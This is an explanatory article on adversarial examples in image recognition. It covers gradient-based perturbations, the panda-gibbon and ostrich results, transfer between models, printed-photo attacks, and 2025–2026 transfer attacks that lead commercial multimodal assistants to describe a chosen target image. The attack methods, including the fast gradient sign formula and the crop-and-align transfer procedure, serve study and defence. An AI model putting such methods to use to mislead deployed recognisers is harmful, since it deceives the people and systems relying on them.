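# Adversarial misclassification of image and speech recognition systems: the panda and gibbon, altered stop signs and inaudible voice commands

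## How image and speech recognisers work, and where an attacker can intervene

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output that a person looking at or listening to the same input would not give. In the best-known case, researchers added a faint layer of computed noise to a photograph of a panda. People still see a panda, but an image recogniser labels the picture a gibbon. Researchers have since produced road signs, printed objects, recordings and inaudible sounds that have similar effects. The study of such attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

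The taxonomy separates attacks by when they happen. During training, an attacker may tamper with the data the model learns from. Once the model is trained and deployed, the attacker controls only its inputs. Attacks at this stage are called evasion, and they use adversarial examples.

### From an image to a label

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each ranges from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

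A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as an image's pixel values, and returns a score for each possible class. In a deep neural network, this function is a chain of simpler functions called layers, which Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) write in *Adversarial Examples* as f(x) = f⁽ᵏ⁾(… f⁽²⁾(f⁽¹⁾(x))). The first layer turns the pixel values into a new list of numbers, the second layer works on that list, and so on through k layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function.

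The final scores can be any size, so a last step converts them into confidences that add up to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. Scores of 4 for "panda", 2 for "gibbon" and 1 for "bear" become confidences of roughly 84, 11 and 4 per cent. A confidence of 99 per cent means only that one score is well above the others. It does not guarantee that the picture looks like that class.

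The developer sets the network's weights by training it on images with known labels. The training program computes a loss, a single number that grows as the network's confidence in the right label falls. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of that confidence, which gives a loss of 0.17 at 84 per cent confidence and 2.3 at 10 per cent. The program then uses calculus to find how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of images.

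### The same calculus, applied to the input

An attacker who has the finished network can run this procedure with the roles exchanged. The weights now stay fixed, and the pixel values become the quantities to adjust. The same chain of derivatives gives the input gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each input value changes. If x is the image, δ the perturbation (the change added to it), J the loss and g the input gradient, then for small changes

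J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Each term adds to the loss when the change has the same sign as the gradient at that pixel, so the attacker raises pixel values where the gradient is positive and lowers them where it is negative. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step. Because the approximation holds only close to the original image, stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

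The altered image has to stay close to the original, or the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Two standard measures of the size of the change are the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If each of the 150,528 values from before shifts by one grey level, 1/255, the L-infinity norm is 1/255, or about 0.0039, and the L2 norm is √150,528 ÷ 255, or about 1.52.

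If only one value in the image changes, from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1. This change is smaller than the uniform shift by the L2 norm, but 255 times as large by the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm also depends on the size of the image. The same uniform shift of one grey level has an L2 size of only 0.11 in a 28 by 28 black-and-white picture of a handwritten digit (784 values). A perturbation "of size 1.5" therefore means little without the norm, the scale and the number of pixels.

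The choice of norm affects what the attack looks like. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, reports that L2 and L-infinity limits tend to spread slight changes over all the pixels. A limit on the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of the changes, concentrates them in a few pixels and looks like salt-and-pepper noise. None of these norms measures what a person notices. Sliding a detailed photograph one pixel to the left produces a large L2 change that hardly anyone would see.

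An attacker can search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which is how Yuan and colleagues state the problem, or fix a budget in advance and search for the most damaging perturbation within it. Biggio and Roli prefer the fixed budget for testing security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the first image that is barely misclassified. They recommend raising the budget step by step and plotting how accuracy falls. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated budget. A model with better ordinary accuracy than another can still have lower robust accuracy at larger budgets.

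### What the attacker wants and knows

A result about an attack means little without its threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and means. The goal may be one chosen wrong output, such as a stop sign that a classifier labels as a speed limit. That is a targeted attack. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output and is easier, as Yuan and colleagues point out, because there are more ways to succeed. With only two classes the distinction disappears. (Biggio and Roli say "error-specific" and "error-generic" instead, because security researchers had already used "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or service.)

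In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the input gradient directly. Few outsiders know the parameters of a commercial product, but Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study this setting is that it tests a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the parameters but may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still trace the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

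*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems, because their owners keep the parameters secret, and argues that limiting the rate of queries can weaken most black-box attacks. An attacker can get around both obstacles by training a separate model, called a surrogate, for the same task, computing an adversarial example on it with full white-box access, and then presenting the result to the real system. The example often fools that system too, which is called transfer. Transfer can work without any queries to the target, though queries help if the attacker uses the target's answers to train the surrogate.

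Biggio and Roli call the black-box setting "zero knowledge" but dispute the claim that the attacker needs no substantial knowledge of the system. Someone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals, which is enough to start building a surrogate.

Attackers outside the laboratory may not use optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation.

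### Spam filters and the first gradient attacks

Evasion attacks predate deep learning. Some of the first systematic work on them concerned spam filters, which in the early 2000s commonly gave each word a weight and added up the weights. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. In the simplest version, the spammer could add up to 20 words to a message and chose those most typical of legitimate mail. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it. A filter that accounted for the spammer's strategy missed 93, under the generous assumption that each side knew the other's costs and methods. When the researchers repeated the game over several rounds, the two sides never settled, and the filter's performance swung between two levels.

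In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek did not assume that the attacker had full knowledge of the filter. They trained two kinds of filter on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. A spammer with no access to the filter could use public word lists to get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could send test messages needed only 30. This spammer found two messages that differed by one word and fell on opposite sides of the filter's threshold, then tried adding dictionary words to the one just on the spam side. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already using them. Label-only attacks on image classifiers also probe the boundary between classes.

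These filters were linear, so a word counted for the same amount whatever else the message contained. For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better. As late as 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025 per cent of the files, and they suspected that nonlinearity protected the detector. But their attack suited linear classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, instead followed the gradient of the nonlinear function.

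Their main test also used PDF files, 500 malicious and 500 harmless, which the classifier judged by how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. Removing content could break a file, so the attack could only add keywords. Five to ten additions nearly always got a malicious file past a linear classifier. Nonlinear support vector machines, which separate the classes with a curved boundary, were harder to evade, but the attack still worked. The researchers then withheld the model and its training data from the simulated attacker, who had to train a surrogate on 100 samples labelled by the target. The success rate fell only slightly. Biggio and Roli regard this as the first experiment to show transfer, at least where the attacker knows which type of classifier to imitate.

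The small neural networks in the study at first seemed much more robust because their output was almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack had no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, many more attacks succeeded. A defence can look strong merely because it leaves an attack without useful gradients, and this problem returned in later work on deep networks.

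The paper also describes an attack on an image classifier, a linear model that recognised handwritten digits. The attack altered a "3" until the classifier labelled it a "7", changing pixel values by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. A person could easily see the alteration. Around the same time, Szegedy and colleagues, who gave adversarial examples their name, found that deep networks misclassify images after changes that people can hardly see. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to learn which features a network relies on, not to attack it, and expected that changing the label would take a visible change to the object or its background.

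### Two processing chains

In a working product, the classifier is one part among several. In a car that reads road signs, light passes through a lens onto a sensor, and the camera's electronics turn the readings into an image. Software may then locate the sign, crop and resize that part of the image, and pass it to a classifier, or it may use a detector, a model that finds and labels objects in one pass. The system usually compares results over several frames before it accepts a sign. Driving software, which may also consult a map or other sensors, then decides whether to show a speed limit, slow down or stop.

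An attack can fail at any step. A printed pattern has to keep working through changes in distance, angle and light, and then through the camera's processing. Vassilev and colleagues point out that detectors are harder to fool because they examine many overlapping regions at different scales, and the attacker has to defeat the labelling in every region that contains the object. A wrong label in one frame also may not change what the car does.

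In a voice assistant, sound moves a membrane in the microphone, which produces a varying voltage. An amplifier strengthens the signal, and a filter removes frequencies too high for the digitiser, which measures the voltage at regular intervals, often 16,000 times a second for speech. At that rate, one second of sound becomes a list of 16,000 numbers, and input gradients and norms apply to it as they do to pixels. The speech recogniser cuts the list into short overlapping slices, typically a few hundredths of a second long, estimates which letters or sounds each slice contains, and assembles the most probable text. Other software then matches the text to a command, such as placing a call or unlocking a door.

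The well-known attacks enter these chains at different points. Some change the input numbers directly, bypassing the camera or microphone. Stickers on a sign change the scene itself, so their effect must survive the camera and all later processing to alter the label. Ultrasonic commands exploit the microphone's slightly nonlinear response, which turns sound above the range of hearing into a signal that the recogniser accepts as speech. The recogniser may then be transcribing that signal correctly. The first attacks on deep image classifiers changed the numbers in the image file, which was the easiest point to intervene.

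## The panda classified as a gibbon

The panda picture dates from 2014 and was not the first adversarial example for a deep network. A year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether a network that labels a photograph correctly will give the same label to any picture extremely close to it. Most researchers assumed it would. That seemed safe, since a change too small to see does not alter what a photograph shows, and these networks already coped well with new photographs that differed far more from anything in their training data.

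### Searching for the smallest change

For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, the researchers looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the classifier f output l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The last condition keeps the result a valid image.

An optimiser cannot work on this directly, because a label does not change gradually. It stays the same and then jumps, so there is no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with the loss for that label, which does change smoothly:

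minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The number c sets the penalty for changing the image. If c is high, the optimiser barely changes the image and the label stays the same, while if c is low, it reaches label l but changes the image more than it needs to. The researchers searched over values of c for a solution that received label l. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, follows the input gradient and estimates how that gradient is changing. If the loss were bowl-shaped, this procedure would find the nearest image with label l exactly. The loss of a deep network has many separate dips, so the procedure finds a small perturbation but not necessarily the smallest one.

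The best-known results came from AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers took photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly and searched for small changes that would make it label them "ostrich". AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their figure an ostrich, although a person can hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 grey levels out of 255. (Distortion is the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of values, which gives a typical change per value and allows comparison between images of different sizes.) The researchers chose the examples at random, and they report that the search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. These networks included a car recogniser with about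 a billion adjustable numbers, which no longer recognised cars after small changes to the pictures.

The researchers took most of their measurements on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 pixels. One small network with two hidden layers misclassified none of its training images and 1.54 per cent of new ones. Perturbations with an average distortion of 0.065 reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. For comparison, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. People could hardly read the digits, yet a classifier still labelled 51 per cent of them correctly. The noise was about 15 times as large as the crafted change but did much less harm. So the direction of a change matters far more than its size, and random testing around an image will almost never find the harmful directions.

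Simpler models had the same weakness. A linear classifier with no hidden layers dropped to zero accuracy at a distortion of 0.062. When the researchers penalised large weights heavily during training, it took a distortion of 0.14 to reduce accuracy to zero, but the model's ordinary test error rose from 7.4 to 20 per cent.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how much AlexNet could amplify a change to its input. For each layer, they found an upper bound on the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. These bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product over all eight layers is about 790,000, leaving aside the network's pooling and normalisation steps. The actual amplification may be far lower, so the large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough bound would rule them out.

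### Altered digits on other networks

Szegedy and colleagues gave each network the images they had altered to fool the others, to test whether an altered image fools only the network it was computed on. This seemed possible because training starts from random weights, which could leave each network with its own blind spots.

Images altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 100 units also caused errors in 6.6 per cent of cases on a network with layers of 200 units, and in 28.9 per cent on a linear classifier. Images altered to fool the larger network caused errors in 20.3 per cent of cases on the smaller one. Larger random noise caused no errors on either network and a 5 per cent error rate on the linear classifier. Images made for the heavily penalised linear classifier transferred best, fooling the two networks nearly half the time. Their perturbations were more than twice as large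 as the others, which probably accounts for part of the higher error rate.

In a second experiment, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained network A (two layers of 100 units) and network B (layers of 123 and 456 units) on the first half, and network C, with the same layout as A, on the second half. For each network, they then altered test images so that it would misclassify them.

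| Test images | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Altered to fool B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Altered to fool C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise of similar size (0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered to fool A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Altered to fool B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Altered to fool C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
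| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations transferred only weakly between networks trained on different halves of the data, causing error rates of 5 to 8 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent on unaltered images. Enlarging them raised the error rate to between 22 and 50 per cent, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The smallest change that fools one network goes just past that network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place. An attacker who cannot see the target's boundary is therefore more likely to cross it with a larger change. Once enlarged, the perturbations transferred much better between A and B, which shared training data, than between A and C, which shared a layout.

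Szegedy and colleagues did not claim to understand why adversarial examples exist, but suggested that they might form tiny pockets scattered everywhere among ordinary images, much like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Nearly every test image would then have such a pocket close by, but random sampling would hardly ever hit one.

### The linear explanation

Two of the same researchers soon gave a different explanation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, and that the pockets are not needed to explain the vulnerability.

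Their argument starts with the precision of the input. An ordinary image file stores each value in steps of 1/255 and discards anything finer. A sensible classifier should therefore ignore a perturbation that changes no value by more than about one step. Now take a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If x is the input, w the list of weights and η the perturbation, the new output is

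w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

The perturbation η adds w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ to the output. If no value may change by more than ε, each term is largest when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one, or η = ε sign(w). Each term then contributes ε times the size of its weight. If the average size of a weight is m, the output rises by εmn.

The largest change to any single value is still ε, however many values there are. The effect on the output grows with n. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the output shifts by

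0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5.

If the signs are random instead, about half the terms push the output up and half push it down, so most of them cancel. The typical shift is then εm√n, or 0.007 × 0.01 × 388 ≈ 0.027. The two perturbations have the same L-infinity and L2 norms and differ only in their signs, but the random one has 1/388 of the effect.

If this output is the score for one class, converting scores into confidences makes the difference even larger. A rise of 10.5 multiplies the odds of that class by more than 36,000, while a rise of 0.027 increases them by less than 3 per cent. The large effect depends on the large number of inputs. With the same weights and the same ε, a crafted change to a 784-pixel image of a digit could shift the output by only 0.055. The effect also depends on the example's assumption that the weights do not shrink in proportion as inputs are added.

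### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers deliberately make deep networks nearly linear because near-linear functions are easier to train. Many networks use units that pass on positive sums unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear between the points where a unit switches on or off.

The argument for linear models then carries over to the loss, with the input gradient g in place of the weights. The most damaging small change within the limit ε is therefore ε sign(g), and the altered image is

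x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label and ∇ₓJ for the input gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs the gradient only once, whereas the search for ostriches needed it many times for each image. That made it cheap enough to produce adversarial examples during training, as a defence. In this form the attack is untargeted.

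A single step works only if the loss keeps rising roughly linearly over the whole distance ε. If adversarial examples were confined to small, scattered regions, a single long step would rarely land in one. The researchers therefore take this crude method's success as evidence for the linear explanation.

To demonstrate the method, they applied it with ε = 0.007 to a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a panda. GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. After the network rescales its inputs, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, so the perturbation changes each value by about one grey level. On the precision argument, a classifier ought to ignore such a small change.

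The panda is a single image, and the paper's error rates come from smaller images with larger perturbations. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a linear classifier mislabelled 99.9 per cent of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3 per cent. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, mislabelled 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. With ε = 0.1 on a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15 per cent and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 per cent.

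A change of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, which is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice because MNIST pixels mostly record either ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily. The altered digits therefore meet the definition of an adversarial example, but they provide little evidence about invisible changes. The perturbations are also about four times as large as those Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST by slow optimisation. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that the single-step method is faster at the expense of a larger perturbation.

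The clearest test used logistic regression to tell threes from sevens. The model computes one linear score, w·x + b, and assigns positive scores to one digit and negative scores to the other. The straight-line argument is exact for this model, so the method finds the worst possible change within the limit. It shifts every image's score towards the other digit by the same amount, ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. The perturbation is the same for every image of a given digit, and to a person it looks like scattered light and dark squares that resemble neither a three nor a seven.

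### Broad regions and shared mistakes

If the direction of a perturbation causes the error, as the linear explanation holds, an image should stay misclassified as it moves further in that direction. The pocket explanation does not predict this. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on one handwritten 4 by varying ε widely, from negative to positive values. The scores for the ten digits changed almost linearly with ε, and the image stayed misclassified over wide ranges of values.

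The explanation also predicts high confidence on inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, because a linear score keeps growing with distance. The researchers gave a maxout network trained on digits 10,000 samples of random noise. It assigned more than 50 per cent probability to some digit for 98.35 per cent of them, with an average confidence of 92.8 per cent. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only close to particular stored points, did not exceed 50 per cent for any of the samples. This model still misclassified 55.4 per cent of adversarial digits, but its average confidence when wrong was only 1.2 per cent. It also generalises poorly, which is one reason few people use such models for photographs.

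The same idea implies that adversarial examples will often transfer from one model to another. Different models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that raises the loss of one will usually raise the loss of another. To test this, the researchers made adversarial digits using the maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. When both the maxout network and the linear classifier got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time. For the maxout and radial basis function networks, the figure was 54.3 per cent. Guessing evenly among the nine wrong digits would give about 11 per cent. If adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets, there would be no obvious reason for two models to make the same mistake. But the radial basis function network was meant to be the nonlinear comparison, so linearity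 does not obviously explain why it agreed so often. Goodfellow and colleagues respond that this network also has a strong linear component, and they accept that their hypothesis does not explain every mistake that transfers. Other researchers have since proposed rival explanations.

Averaging several networks gave little protection against adversarial examples. The researchers trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and combined their outputs. The combined networks misclassified 91.1 per cent of adversarial digits computed against all twelve, and 87.9 per cent of those computed against only one.

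### Commercial models that describe images

AlexNet and GoogLeNet are long out of date, and most people now use image recognisers built into general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which take a picture and a question and output free text. Their parameters are secret, so an outside attacker has to rely on attacks transferring from public models, which several groups tried in 2025 and 2026. The output is not limited to a fixed list of labels, so the attacker picks a second, unrelated photograph as the target and tries to make the model describe it instead of the picture it was given.

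An early attack by Dong and colleagues in 2023 succeeded on only 22 per cent of images against Bard, then Google's chatbot. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined why such attacks failed. The perturbations looked like even noise with no recognisable structure, and in about a fifth of the failures the model described the picture in vague terms such as "blurry" or "abstract".

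Their own attack uses three versions of CLIP, a public model that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers so that a picture and its caption end up close together. At each of 300 steps, the program crops a random part of the picture being altered, covering at least half of it, and enlarges the crop to full size. It compares the crop's numbers with those of the target photograph, then moves every pixel value by about one grey level in whichever direction brings the two sets of numbers closer, and limits the total change to 16 grey levels. This repeats the fast gradient sign method, with similarity to a target in place of the loss. The cropping matters most because it forces every part of the picture to carry some recognisable detail of the target, and most attacks failed without it.

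The researchers had the same commercial model describe both the altered picture and the target photograph. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counted as a success. Across 100 images, the attack's success rate was 95 per cent against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94 per cent against o1, 78 per cent against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37 per cent against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

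These rates depend heavily on the threshold. Under the judge's instructions, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that the descriptions share a general theme but are not highly similar, while a score of 0.5 requires the same subject. When Li and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 images, the success rate for GPT-4o was 86.8 per cent at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4 per cent at 0.5 and 5.6 per cent at 0.9. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fell from 19.4 per cent at 0.3 to 5.5 per cent at 0.5. The judge is also instructed not to mark down extra details that do not contradict the other description, so a reply that mentions both the original subject and the target could still pass. Against GPT-4o, then, the attack usually gets the target's subject into the description but seldom produces a full description of the target photograph.

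The size of the perturbation matters as much. A limit of 16 grey levels allows 16 times the change made to the panda. With a limit of 8 levels, the success rate at the 0.3 threshold was 82 per cent for GPT-4o, 46 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a limit of 4, the rates were 26, 11 and 1 per cent. The researchers measured visibility only with mathematical norms. The altered pictures still look like the originals, but calling the successful perturbations imperceptible somewhat overstates how hard they are to see.

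#### Tests on the models of 2026

Newer models are still vulnerable. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, kept the limit of 16 grey levels but used five surrogates and added two steps. The first compares the altered picture with the target not only as a whole but also by matching small patches that are similar. The second varies the picture's brightness and colour balance during the computation, so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact rendering. They used 1,000 pairs of images for each model and counted an attack as successful only if the similarity was at least 0.5. They also ran the 2025 attack on the same pairs with the same five surrogates.

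| Model | Attack of Li and colleagues | Attack of Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 82.2% |

In August 2026 the researchers repeated the test on five more recent models. The new attack succeeded on 55.7 to 61.4 per cent of pairs for the three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Lenient judging is unlikely to explain these rates, since two older attacks in the main test scored below 1 per cent on average under the same judge.

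The Claude models were the hardest to fool in 2025 and among the easiest in this test. The difference may come from changes in the models, the additional surrogates, or the request for descriptions of at most 25 words, which leaves less room for details to differ.

A second study from the same month shows how much the set-up matters. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) cover parts of a picture and ask an open model, Qwen3-VL, to describe what is left. They then concentrate the perturbation in the regions that affect the descriptions most. With the perturbation limited to 16 grey levels, 100 pairs and a threshold of 0.3, their attack succeeded on 93 per cent of pairs for GPT-5, 81 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, without querying those models. When they used the target model itself to find the sensitive regions, which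 took 121 queries per image, the rates rose to 97, 85 and 70 per cent. People who checked 300 of the judge's decisions agreed with 93.7 per cent of them.

The two 2026 studies disagree about how well the older attack works. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that the method of Li and colleagues fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9 per cent of cases. Jia and colleagues report 42.5 per cent for the same method and model, even though they used a stricter threshold, which should have lowered the figure. The choice of surrogates, the wording of the request and the small sample in the first study may all contribute to the difference. A single success rate from this literature is therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable a particular model is. The finding that most altered pictures can mislead current models is better supported, because the two groups reached it with different methods.

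#### Reasoning and image filters

Many of these models can reason at length before they answer, which might give them a chance to notice that something is wrong. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted a variety of attacks better when they spent more computation on reasoning, though with important exceptions. (Wojciech Zaremba was also an author of the 2013 paper.)

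Altered images seem to be a harder case. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that a version of o1 that accepts images was far less accurate on altered pictures from the earlier attack on Bard than on the originals. In a related test, LLaVA-1.5, an open model with no special defence, described the altered pictures, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified them from the descriptions alone. Letting Claude reason at length did not improve the results, probably because the reasoning started from a description that was already wrong. Reasoning also seems to help little against direct attacks. Li and colleagues had almost the same success on o1 as on GPT-4o, and the attack that used Qwen3-VL fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 60 per cent of cases with extended reasoning and 64 per cent without it.

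Filtering the picture before the model receives it makes the attack less effective. Jia and colleagues tried six filters on 100 pairs for each of the six models in the table. Without a filter, their attack succeeded in 85.5 per cent of cases on this smaller set. JPEG compression lowered the rate to 80.3 per cent, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its three-by-three neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5 per cent. The most effective filter, a trained model called DISCO that tries to restore the original image, lowered it to 58.7 per cent. The attack includes no step designed to survive these filters, so an attack adapted to them might succeed more often.

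## Printed photographs, a turtle taken for a rifle, and labels stuck on objects

An attacker who cannot access the image file has to put the perturbation in front of the camera. Printing and photographing a picture blurs fine detail, shifts colours and adds noise, and in 2016 nobody knew whether a change of a few grey levels would survive that. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered images, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the photographs through Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier they were attacking.

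### Photographs of printed pages

They altered the images in three ways. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. The basic iterative method takes repeated steps of one grey level and keeps the total change to any pixel value within ε. The least-likely class method takes the same small steps, but towards the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability for the original image. It produces more striking mistakes, such as labelling a dog an aeroplane, whereas the other two methods may only cause one breed of sled dog to be mistaken for another.

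The researchers printed several images on each sheet with an ordinary office printer and put QR codes in the corners. They photographed the sheets under normal indoor lighting with a hand-held phone, pointed roughly straight at the page. A program then used the QR codes to straighten each photograph and cut out the images. For each method and each value of ε, they chose 102 images at random. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that still fooled the classifier after printing and photographing, counting only images that it had labelled correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it.

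| Attack method | ε = 2 grey levels | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 38.9% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.3% | 47.6% | 47.9% | 59.6% |
| Least-likely class | 17.9% | 9.7% | 13.7% | 27.8% |

The fast method, the crudest of the attacks, survived printing and photographing best. It was the weakest on the image files themselves, where, with ε = 16, it left the classifier's accuracy at 36 per cent, while the least-likely class method reduced it to 1 per cent. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods find finer patterns that depend on exact pixel values, which the printer and camera destroy. In a further test that supports this, the researchers selected images that the classifier had mislabelled with at least 80 per cent confidence, which ought to have been the strongest examples. With ε = 16, the share that survived rose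 to 94.9 per cent for the fast method but fell to 40 per cent for the basic iterative method.

These survival rates overstate the effect of the smaller perturbations, because the classifier also mislabelled many photographs of unaltered printouts. With the fast method at ε = 16, it got 64 per cent of the altered photographs and 20 per cent of the unaltered ones wrong. At ε = 2 the figures were 46 and 34 per cent. For the least-likely class method at ε = 4 they were 24 and 23 per cent, so printing had removed almost all of the effect. The panda's perturbation, at about one grey level, was smaller than any the researchers printed.

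They also applied distortions one at a time to 1,000 altered images on a computer, to find out which part of the process makes the alterations fail. Changes in brightness and contrast restored the correct label for fewer than 5 per cent of the images altered by the fast and basic iterative methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored it for up to 80 or 90 per cent of the images altered by the iterative methods.

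Kurakin and colleagues did not account for the printer or the camera when they computed the perturbations, so they regard their rates as a lower bound. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment with attacks that do account for them, by computing the loss from the classifier's output on the printed and photographed image. With perturbation limits between 2 and 16 grey levels, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases, although the test used only six images. Printing was the main obstacle to the attacks. The same perturbations worked poorly on the image files, because the attack had fitted them to the printed versions.

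A flat page in front of a phone is still an easy case for the attacker. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, notes that Kurakin and colleagues' pictures seem to work only when lighting, distance and angle vary little.

### Averaging over viewpoints

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues set out to make a solid object that a classifier mislabels from any side. Their method, expectation over transformation, simulates changes in viewpoint and lighting while computing the perturbation.

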